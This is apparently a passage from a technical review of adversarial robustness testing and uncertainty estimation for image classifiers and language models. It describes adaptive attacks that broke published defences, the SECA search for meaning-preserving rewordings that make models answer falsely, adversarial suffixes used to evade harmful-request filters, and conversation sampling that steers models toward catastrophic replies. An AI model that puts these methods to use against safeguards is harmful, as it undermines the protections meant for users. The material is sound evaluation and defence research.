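*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that the estimate can be badly wrong. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that a defence that relies on masking exploits a weakness in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

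Goodfellow's counterexample adds a rounding step at the front of a vulnerable classifier, so that each pixel value moves up to the next of 255 levels. The classifier behaves almost exactly as before, because digital pictures usually have about that many levels. But its output is now flat everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random points almost surely land on the flat parts, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER uses these gradients to estimate how much the output can change, so it rates the classifier as highly robust, even though an attacker who changes a pixel by a whole level gets the same effect as before.

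CLEVER is meant only for functions with a limited slope, which excludes a staircase function because it has jumps. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which has a limited slope but can be so narrow that random sampling will almost never find it. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in the same way, and the user then gets a good score with no warning.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues reply that they designed CLEVER for people who can see how the network works and can therefore work around the rounding step. Since rounding barely changes a picture, they calculate gradients as if the step returned its input exactly. They also use the network's raw scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and they argue that sampling many random points helps to escape small regions where the gradient is masked.

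With the workaround, masking no longer raised the CLEVER score in a test on 100 ImageNet pictures. With the second most likely class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when it first reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three, and 0.115 when it first compressed the picture as a JPEG.

This answers the staircase example, at least when the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The reply helps much less when nobody has noticed the masking, and the estimate is still not a bound. Provable bounds exist for some methods, including one based on voting over noisy copies of the input.

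### Ensembles as a defence

Researchers have proposed ensembles as a defence because an attacker has to fool most of the members at once. One design described in *CARE* (2024), "specialists + 1", adds members trained on subsets of the classes to one trained on all of them. *CARE* also describes how other researchers then evaded ensembles of decision trees, in one case without knowing the details of the classifier, and showed that adaptive attackers could defeat ensemble defences with little difficulty. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports similarly disappointing results for ensembles whose members each see a differently transformed copy of the picture. *CARE* still describes the general question of whether ensembles are an effective defence as open.

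The linear case explains why members that fail separately under random noise can fail together under attack. Suppose an ensemble's five members have equal margins and equally steep scores, and each member's most harmful direction is perpendicular to the others'. Random noise then affects their scores almost independently. If each member fails on 1% of random changes, at least three fail on about one change in 100,000, so majority voting makes failures about a thousand times rarer.

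An attacker needs to fool three of the five members. Combining the harmful directions of three members in equal parts moves each of their scores 1/√3 times as far as an attack of the same size on that member alone, so the attacker needs a change only √3, or about 1.7, times as large. With 10,000 inputs, the combined attack still moves each of the three scores about 58 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

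Real ensemble members usually offer less protection than this, because classifiers trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. An ensemble could do better if changes that harmed one member helped another, but low correlation between the members' ordinary errors doesn't show that this happens.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It gives the classifier several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small random changes to colour and contrast. Classifiers attached to several of the network's internal layers then each score the possible labels. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores by shifting them so that no layer or label can dominate through one very high score, then taking each label's third-highest score across the layers.

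The defence took little compute to run and appeared to work. Without training on adversarial examples, it reportedly kept 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes). A more intuitive reason to believe in it was that when an attack pushed a blank picture towards the label "cat", the picture took on cat-like features, as tends to happen with classifiers that really are robust.

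Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original evaluation was too weak. As one check, they retrained the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found only 60% of these examples. They also plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, caused mainly by the random processing. An attack that follows the gradient would easily get stuck on such a surface.

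They then trained the defence with its published code and built up an attack in stages. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack developed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
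| Gradients also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while developing the attack and putting it back for the test. Pictures designed to fool this simpler copy worked better against the full defence than pictures designed on the full defence itself. They should mostly have failed if CrossMax had been the source of real robustness, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradient the attack needed. The tests used only 100 pictures, which leaves the final figures uncertain by several points, but an error of that size is far too small to make the original claim correct.

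All of these techniques were already known, but the attack was adaptive because the researchers chose and combined them for this defence. AutoAttack, which applies the same procedure to every classifier, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than five times as high as the adaptive attack did.

Attackers make mistakes too. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who reports a successful attack.

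### Searching for natural rewordings

Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the language-model defences they examined had passed fixed tests but failed against adaptive attacks. A search can also look for ordinary mistakes, using questions that nobody would think suspicious. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for natural rewordings of a multiple-choice question that lead a model to a false answer.

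The search starts with the original question and the wrong option that the model rates most probable. In each round, one language model writes new wordings of the current candidates. The system keeps those that make the wrong option more probable than any wording so far, and a second language model checks that they keep the original meaning. The three most harmful wordings go on to the next round. The search considers up to 270 rewordings per question, with three rewordings of each of three candidates in at most 30 rounds. For "What is the wild progenitor of maize?", the candidates included "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?"

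Liang and colleagues used 347 questions from MMLU on which every target model initially favoured the correct answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged to be false or unfaithful to the question. The models ran at temperature 1, so they sometimes answered wrongly even with the original wording. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the 16 subjects.

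| Model | Original, one try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, one try | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |

GPT-4o mini hardly ever failed on the original wording, even with 30 tries, but it gave a false answer 18% of the time on a single try with SECA's wording.

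The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the search, because Liang and colleagues compared SECA with the original question and with an older attack that swaps individual tokens, but not with ordinary paraphrases. Testing one random paraphrase per question would have given the failure rate that a perturbation test measures, and taking the worst of 270 paraphrases written without feedback would have shown what the search adds beyond trying many paraphrases.

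*Brittlebench* offers a rough substitute. Its paraphrases did not change the average multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas SECA's wordings raised that model's failure rate on a single try by about 22 percentage points. The two studies used different questions, and an average can hide changes in both directions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is consistent with Liang and colleagues' expectation that harmful wordings are rare and hard to find without a search.

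For the same reason, SECA's success rates don't estimate how often users will encounter failures. Liang, in a summary for the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, presents the work as showing the importance of everyday variation in language. The work shows that natural-sounding wordings can cause failures, but it doesn't measure how often people type them.

The check that a variant keeps its meaning also has to be more reliable for a search than for a random test. Random changes produce faulty variants by accident, but a search favours them because changing what a question asks is an easy way to make a wrong option more likely. Two human annotators accepted only 77% and 68% of the rewordings that SECA's checker had accepted. If a third of SECA's final wordings were faulty, they could in principle account for every success against GPT-4o mini. That is unlikely, but the reported error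 rate of zero is not independent evidence against it, since it comes from the same checker that filtered the wordings.

### Attacks on answers from a document

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapted SECA to newer models that answer questions from a supplied document. The attack changes only the wording of the question. Where answer probabilities are unavailable, another language model rates how badly each reply departs from the document, and the search keeps the wording with the worst rating. The table gives the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful.

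| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Documents with deliberately false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because in that test a faithful answer repeats a claim that contradicts common knowledge. A model that drops the false claim and gives the true answer counts as a failure. This is a fair test of whether a model sticks to its document, but it is weak evidence of whether the model tells users the truth. Across the commercial models, about 23% of the failures SECA produced also involved refusing, hedging or claiming to lack information, which is usually less harmful than a confident falsehood.

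For the open-weight models, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. For Llama 3.1 8B on general topics, an attack that swapped words for synonyms never succeeded, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have found no failures. The version of SECA that uses the model's probabilities succeeded on 20% of the questions the model had answered faithfully, and an attack that added at most three tokens to the end of the unchanged question succeeded on 53%. Sharma and colleagues caution that this last attack isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it doesn't reword the question.

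## Voting over altered copies of a question

An evaluator can combine perturbations with an ensemble by giving each member a different variant of the question. The evaluator collects an answer to each variant from one or more models, groups the answers that mean the same thing and counts the answers in each group. The evaluator can then treat a wide spread across groups as a warning that the answer may be wrong, or use the largest group's answer as the final one.

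Disagreement among answers to reworded copies of a question can signal a mistake even when a majority vote doesn't correct it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether the rapper Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. GPT-3 wrongly answered no, with a probability of 92%, so repeating the question would nearly always have produced the same mistake. Four rewordings produced two yeses and two noes. That split is a good reason to doubt the original answer, but "no" still wins a vote over all five wordings by three to two.

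### The spread as a warning

SPUQ, short for sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification, gives the answer to the original question a confidence score between 0 and 1.

1. Make *k* variants of the question *x*₀ by paraphrasing it, adding meaningless characters such as extra question marks, or changing the model's standing instructions. The temperature may also go up.
2. Collect one answer to the original, *y*₀, and one to each variant, *y*₁ to *yₖ*.
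3. Average the similarity *s* between *y*₀ and the other answers, giving more weight to variants that stay close to the original:

*c* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ s*(*y*₀, *yᵢ*) / Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = *s*(*x*₀, *xᵢ*)

In the Jay-Z example, two of the four other answers match the original answer, so with equal weights the confidence is 0.5. The weights are meant to limit the effect of bad paraphrases, but a paraphrase that only drops the word "not" may still look very similar to the original question.

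Gao and colleagues tested five OpenAI and Google models and measured expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a method gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, its error is 0.3. SPUQ cut the error by about half on average across four sets of questions. On news summaries, it reduced GPT-3's error from 0.39 with plain resampling to 0.21. The benefit levelled off at about five variants.

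Rewording doesn't account for all of SPUQ's reduction in calibration error. In all five published tuning runs for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the chosen settings also raised the temperature above its usual 0.7. A higher temperature makes answers vary more, which lowers the confidence score and so reduces the calibration error of an overconfident model, even without rewording. The tuning also needed 30 questions with known answers. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the score separates right answers from wrong ones, since a model that is right 70% of the time would have an error of zero if every answer got 70% confidence. However, SPUQ's scores had the highest correlation with accuracy in most of the tests.

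Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason to expect variation across rewordings to be informative. They treat the truth and the model as smooth functions of the input, then move the input slightly in directions that leave the truth unchanged. If the random moves have standard deviation σ, the variance of the model's output is approximately

σ² ‖∇*f*‖² sin² θ

where ∇*f* is the gradient of the model's output and θ is the angle between it and the gradient of the truth. When the two gradients point the same way, θ is zero and the output doesn't vary. Variation therefore shows that the model is responding to something irrelevant. The absence of variation shows much less. A model whose output is always five too high has exactly the same gradient as the truth, so it is perfectly stable and always wrong.

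The method itself looks at how varied the questions are that could have led to a given answer.

1. Make nine paraphrases, and put each of the ten wordings to the model several times.
2. Pick one answer per wording at random. Build a table of the similarities between every pair of wordings and another for every pair of answers, then divide each row by its total so that it adds up to 1. Call the resulting tables *Pₓ* and *Pᵧ*.
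3. Multiply them. Entry (*j*, *i*) of *PᵧPₓ* is the probability of reaching wording *i* by starting from answer *j*, stepping to a similar answer, and then stepping from that answer's wording to a similar wording.
4. Take the ten entries *pᵢ* that pair each answer with its own wording, and calculate −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.
5. Repeat with new random picks and average the results.

Suppose each wording has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.47 with every other wording, and answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If all ten answers match, every *pᵢ* is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If all ten differ, every *pᵢ* is 0.19 and the score is 3.16, correctly indicating more uncertainty. But if each wording were as similar to the others as to itself, every entry of *Pₓ* would be 0.1, and the score would be 2.30 whatever the answers were. The method therefore works only if the similarity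 measure distinguishes between the paraphrases. This may help explain why Song and colleagues got better results from a genetic algorithm than from ChatGPT's paraphrases. The algorithm produces more varied wordings by recombining and altering earlier ones.

The table gives the AUROC of Inv-Entropy and of methods that resample the original question, including semantic entropy. The comparison used GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT's paraphrases.

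| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best resampling method | Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | Inv-Entropy, several answers per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Natural Questions | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The full method came first on every dataset, but only its lead on MMLU is large compared with the stated margins of error of about 0.05. With one answer per wording, it did about as well as the best resampling method on most datasets and worse on MMLU, so much of its advantage came from collecting more answers. Kernel language entropy, one of the rival methods, scored 0.33 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests an error in how it was run, perhaps a reversed sign.

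*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an independent comparison, found no clear winner. It gave every method in the table below five answers per question. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used the original question and four rewordings, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against repeated samples, used only the original wording. The scores are AUROCs averaged over GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models.

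| Method | Wordings | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | One | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| SPUQ | Five | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | One | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Inv-Entropy | Five | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Rewording helped most on TriviaQA with the two stronger models. For GPT-5-mini, SPUQ scored 0.79, compared with 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT. Rewording did worse on CoQA, whose questions are part of a conversation, perhaps because it can easily obscure what "he" or "it" refers to. Inv-Entropy had the lowest average calibration error of these methods, at 0.12, but that comparison is less reliable because most of the methods needed a further step to turn their scores into confidences.

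Methods that combined several signals did better overall. SteerConf, one of the strongest, prompts the model with the question under instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident and has it state its confidence each time. It then multiplies the mean stated confidence by a measure of its steadiness and by the share of answers that match the most common one. For example, if the mean is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1 (which gives a steadiness of 0.9) and four of five answers match, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

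### The majority as the answer

*MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025) tested the vote on a much larger scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of 376,201 questions in five ways, separate calls to the same model answered the original and the rewordings, and the most common answer became the final one. Cho and Watson describe these calls as independent agents, but they share one set of weights and therefore many of the same mistakes. The table gives accuracy weighted toward larger datasets.

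| Type of question | Original wording | Average of all six wordings | Vote | Right under all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contained in a supplied passage | 92.1% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 69.0% |
| Multiple choice | 76.3% | 71.8% | 76.8% | 47.4% |
| Free answer without a passage | 55.9% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 32.9% |
| All | 68.6% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

The vote was 3.5 points more accurate than a typical wording but 1.2 points less accurate than asking the original question. The vote is also slightly behind in an unweighted average over the datasets, at 70.9% against 71.4% for the original question, but that result depends on what looks like a misprint. For free answers on TruthfulQA, the paper reports that 61.8% of questions were right under every wording and 28.1% were right by vote. This is impossible, because a vote is right whenever every wording is. If the two figures were swapped by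 mistake, the vote's average rises to about 71.8%, slightly ahead of the original question.

Some of the loss probably came from faulty rewordings. Cho and Watson asked for "radically different" versions and did not filter out those that changed the meaning. For example, a question about which organisms break down decaying plants in moist forests became one about what type of forest such organisms live in. A correct answer to the reworded question counts as a vote for a wrong answer to the original.

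Voting raised accuracy on the test questions from 47.7% to 54.7% on MathQA, a set of maths problems. The model's answers varied so much between wordings that it answered only 9% of the questions correctly under all six. Voting over six answers to the original question might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Adding voters may not overcome the effect of a damaged question. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, gave maths problems to six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They added random punctuation, common misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, or typing errors that other researchers had chosen to cause wrong answers. Each "agent" was another sample from the same model, given the same altered problem. Increasing the number of agents from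 one to 25 raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, with most of the gain coming from the first five.

For most models, five agents nearly closed the gap between clean problems and those with light punctuation noise. A gap of about eight points on average remained for misspellings. Even with 25 agents, typically more than 10% of the answers that were right on the clean problems became wrong on the misspelled ones. Some answers would have changed anyway because the model was sampling at random, but the study did not run the clean problems twice to measure how many.

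A vote can even widen the accuracy gap between clean and altered questions, because the more common answer wins the vote more often than it appears in single samples. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples when the question is clean and in 45% when it is misspelt. A vote among 25 samples is right 85% of the time on the clean version but only 31% on the misspelt one, which widens the gap from 15 points to 54. If the misspelling lowers the rate only from 90% to 80%, both votes are right more than 99% of the time. Wrong answers to maths problems are usually more scattered, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

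Alavi and colleagues did not test agents that each read a differently altered copy of the question. That might work better for misspellings, since a word garbled in one copy could be intact in another. But if the user's question is the only copy, any rewording has to start from the misspelt version.

### What averaging can promise

If a model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can average them across wordings instead of counting votes. Let *pᵢ* be the answer probabilities for wording *i*, and *qᵢ* the probabilities for the same wording with a typing error added. If *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or any other measure that is convex in both distributions together, then

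*D*(*p̄*, *q̄*) ≤ (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* *D*(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*)

where *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages over all *n* wordings. The typing errors therefore can't move the averaged prediction further than they move the individual predictions on average.

Averaging a model's predictions over several wordings of a question can cancel out the effect of a typing error if the error moves the predictions in opposite directions. Suppose the error lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 50% under one wording and raises it from 50% to 90% under another. Each prediction has moved by 0.4, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, but the average is 70% both before and after the error. If the error had lowered "yes" by 40 points under both wordings, the average would also have fallen by 40 points.

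This guarantee is limited. The averaged prediction can still be less stable than the single most stable wording. A majority answer can also flip when the average barely moves, for example from 51% to 49%. The inequality also doesn't involve the correct answer, so two identical sets of wrong predictions have a divergence of zero. Similarly, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that the accuracy of a committee of models does not by itself establish that its decisions survive small changes to the input. Maloyan measures stability separately, by comparing the next-token probabilities under the original prompt with those under the most disruptive permitted change.

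For numerical forecasts, averaging does offer a promise about accuracy. If *fᵢ* are the forecasts, *f̄* is their average and *y* is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), then

(*f̄* − *y*)² = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *y*)² − variance of the *fᵢ*

The squared error of the average forecast is no larger than the individual forecasts' squared errors are on average, because the difference between the two is the variance of the forecasts, which is never negative. If three wordings give 50%, 60% and 70% and the event happens, the individual squared errors average 0.167, while the average forecast has an error of 0.16. The 70% forecast has a smaller error, 0.09, but nobody knows beforehand which wording will give the best forecast.

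Automated forecasters already combine several answers to the same question. In late 2024, the top entry in an AI forecasting tournament run by Metaculus, a prediction platform, ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. A proposal called opinion fuzzing varies the wording and a persona, such as a sceptic or a specialist, as well as the model, and examines the pattern of answers as well as their average. If asking whether a target is "achievable" produces higher forecasts than asking how likely it is, the forecaster can correct for the difference or at least report it. At late-2025 prices, 400 short calls cost between about $0.10 and $4, depending on the model.

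The proposal lists several limits. If none of the models knows the answer, their forecasts may cluster tightly around a wrong answer, and models with similar training do not produce fully independent forecasts. A simulated specialist and a simulated sceptic may not disagree the way real people would. The proposal also leaves open what background research to give the models, which may matter more than the wording of the question. The method wastes money on questions that someone could look up.

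### Votes that come with a guarantee

For images, a vote over altered copies can provide a guarantee that no small change, however cleverly chosen, will alter the result. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has a classifier label each copy and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label stays the same for any change smaller than

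*R* = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

When there are only two labels, the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Among all classifiers that give label A to 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a straight boundary between A and B. For 90% of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the original image. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary has to cover that whole distance before A loses its majority, and any other classifier with the same 90% requires at least as large a move.

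The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared effects on every pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows every pixel to change by 0.0064, or about 1.6 of the usual 255 brightness levels. The random noise is much larger, with a typical total size of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. The guaranteed radius is small because it covers changes in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. The guarantee holds against adaptive attacks because it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. But it ensures only that the label chosen by the vote stays the same, and that label may be wrong.

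Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. The tester uses a small first batch of noisy copies to identify the leading label, and a separate, larger batch to measure how often the network returns it. The tester then calculates a lower confidence bound on *p*_A by the Clopper–Pearson method, which rules out values of *p*_A too low to make the observed count plausible. Setting *p*_B to 1 minus this bound gives a safe value of *R*. If the bound isn't above 0.5, the tester doesn't certify a label. The table gives the certified radius at 95% confidence when σ is 0.5.

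| Noisy copies | *R* if 90% of copies agree | *R* if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 2.01 |

When 90% of the copies agree, a thousand copies are enough to certify most of the true radius of 0.64. Large radii require far more copies, because the tester has to show that *p*_A is extremely close to 1. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and 99.9% confidence. Their ImageNet classifier was both correct and certified against changes of size 0.5 on 49% of the pictures.

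### Why the guarantee carries over poorly to text

Words are discrete, so a tester can't add 0.01 to "rolls". A tester can add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, but replacing a single word may then change those numbers by much more than the certified radius. Open-ended replies also have no fixed set of labels to vote on.

Small edits can change the correct answer, which is a problem for edit distance (the number of characters or words changed), even though it seems a more natural measure. Changing one digit in the baker problem, so that the baker sells 35 rolls instead of 31, changes the answer from 17 to 13. A model certified to give the same answer after any one-character edit must get at least one of the two versions wrong. A harmless paraphrase, meanwhile, may change most of the words and fall far outside any certifiable radius.

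Certificates for text tend to cover a specified kind of edit. In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu adapted smoothing to text classifiers by randomly replacing words with synonyms and taking a vote over the classifier's outputs. The guarantee covers only substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms, so its usefulness depends on the quality of the list, and it doesn't cover reordered sentences.

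Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects a filter that detects harmful requests. Attackers sometimes try to evade such filters by adding a string of nonsense to the end of a request. The method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and blocks the request if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the method is guaranteed to block the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request on its own.

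With a limit of 20 tokens, this takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number grows very quickly, and a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions needs more than 166,000 checks. More checks also create more chances to block a harmless request by mistake. The certificate does not cover a harmful request that the attacker has reworded so that the filter no longer recognises it.

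### Bounds over a stated distribution

A tester can avoid having to define a small edit by using a statistical certificate, which gives bounds on how often a model fails on inputs from a stated distribution rather than a guarantee about every possible change. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a framework that Amazon researchers developed with the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to produce such certificates for whole conversations.

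The framework represents possible prompts as points in a network and links those with related meanings. It then samples conversations in several ways. The simplest picks each prompt independently. Another follows the links, as a user might move from one question to a related one. The most demanding chooses each prompt based on the previous ones, to imitate someone steering the model towards a harmful reply. A ChatGPT-based judge labels replies as catastrophic or not, and the Clopper–Pearson method converts the count into lower and upper bounds on the true rate. For example, if 35 of 50 sampled conversations ended in a catastrophic reply, the 95% bounds would be about 55% and 82%.

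The researchers found lower risks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier than for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1. For one distribution of conversations about cybercrime, the lower bound on DeepSeek-R1's risk was above 70%. Nova Premier did well largely because its built-in safeguards often blocked potentially unsafe content, so its result reflects the whole product as much as the model.

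These bounds apply to long conversations and to models that can be tested only through a company's servers, where a guarantee like the one for images is unavailable. But they hold only for the distribution that produced the conversations. Even the most demanding distribution represents a particular way of steering a model, and an attacker who searches differently may succeed far more often than the upper bound. The bounds also depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. If the judge misses a tenth of the catastrophic replies, drawing more conversations will narrow the bounds around a rate that is too low.

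## What large models make harder to test

The tests described so far need many answers, and each answer from a large model is expensive. If an evaluator writes 20 variants of each of 500 questions and samples ten answers to every variant from each of five models, the test produces 500 × 20 × 5 × 10 = 500,000 answers.

In 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. The table gives the cost of the whole test at each set of prices, assuming that all five models are priced the same and each prompt has 200 tokens.

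| Length of each answer | At GPT-5's launch price | At Claude Opus 4.5's launch price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (a short answer) | $225 | $750 |
| 10,000 tokens (long reasoning) | about $50,000 | about $126,000 |

Evaluators therefore save computing power in ways that can affect their results. *Brittlebench* involved more than 1,800 runs, but it collected only one answer per variant and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which it describes as common because computing power is limited. Its figures for GPT-5 may not apply when the model reasons at length.

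The best place to save depends on the purpose of the test. With *Q* questions, *V* variants of each and *S* samples of each variant, the variance of a model's mean accuracy is approximately

*a*/*Q* + *b*/(*QV*) + *c*/(*QVS*)

where *a* is the variance between questions, *b* the variance between wordings of a question and *c* the variance between samples. If these are 0.17, 0.06 and 0.02, the full test has a standard error of 1.86 percentage points, and a test with one sample per variant has a standard error of 1.87. Nine-tenths of the budget buys almost nothing if the evaluator only wants mean accuracy. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the evaluator needs at least two samples per variant, or 100,000 answers in total.

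### Estimating the full grid from a part of it

Another way to save money is to collect some of the answers and estimate the rest. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose PromptEval, a method for tests that put every question into each of a fixed set of templates.

1. Ask a small share of the template–question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
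2. Fit a model in which the probability of a right answer to question *j* in template *i* is 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)). Here θ*ᵢ* measures how well the template works and β*ⱼ* how hard the question is.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy by combining the real marks with the fitted probabilities for the pairs that nobody asked.

On MMLU, this method estimated how accuracy varied across 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median accuracy took only about 200 answers per subject, but estimating the extremes took more. This is a drawback because the low end matters most to users who happen to write a bad prompt.

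The formula also assumes that a better template helps on every question. If θ is one unit higher, a 50% chance of a right answer rises to 73%, and a 90% chance rises to 96%. But the data from Maia Polo and colleagues show that templates often suit some subjects and not others. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten points, but the differences were much smaller when averaged over all 57 subjects. The researchers fitted each subject separately, which handles this problem across subjects but not across questions within a subject.

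PromptEval also needs prompt templates that are shared across questions. If an evaluator writes 20 separate paraphrases of each question, the third paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so the method can't estimate how well "paraphrase 3" works.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate the spread of accuracy across templates without estimating the difficulty of each question. Suppose an evaluator collects three answers for each of 100 templates. If every template had a true accuracy of 70%, about 34 would score 100% and three would score zero by chance. The method assumes that the true accuracies follow a mixture of Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, and finds the mixture that best fits the counts of correct answers after accounting for this chance variation.

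With 300 answers on MMLU, the new method's average error was 3.68 points, compared with 8.53 for the basic version of PromptEval. A version of PromptEval that also used the text of the templates did better when more answers were collected. The new method treats answers as independent, so it can rate a template as bad just because it happened to get three hard questions. It also estimates only the distribution of accuracy, so it can't identify the questions whose answers change.

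The same approach can use only five tries to estimate how often a model would answer correctly 60 times in a row. Raising the observed success rate to the 60th power gives very poor estimates. A model with an 80% chance of success has almost no chance of 60 successes in a row, but it gets all five tries right 33% of the time, and the calculation then predicts certain success. Tironi and colleagues reduced the average error in estimating this score and a related one from 13.7 to 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions. On sets of 30 to 53 maths problems, the error fell only from 14.8 to 6.6 points, probably in part because there were fewer problems to estimate the curve from.

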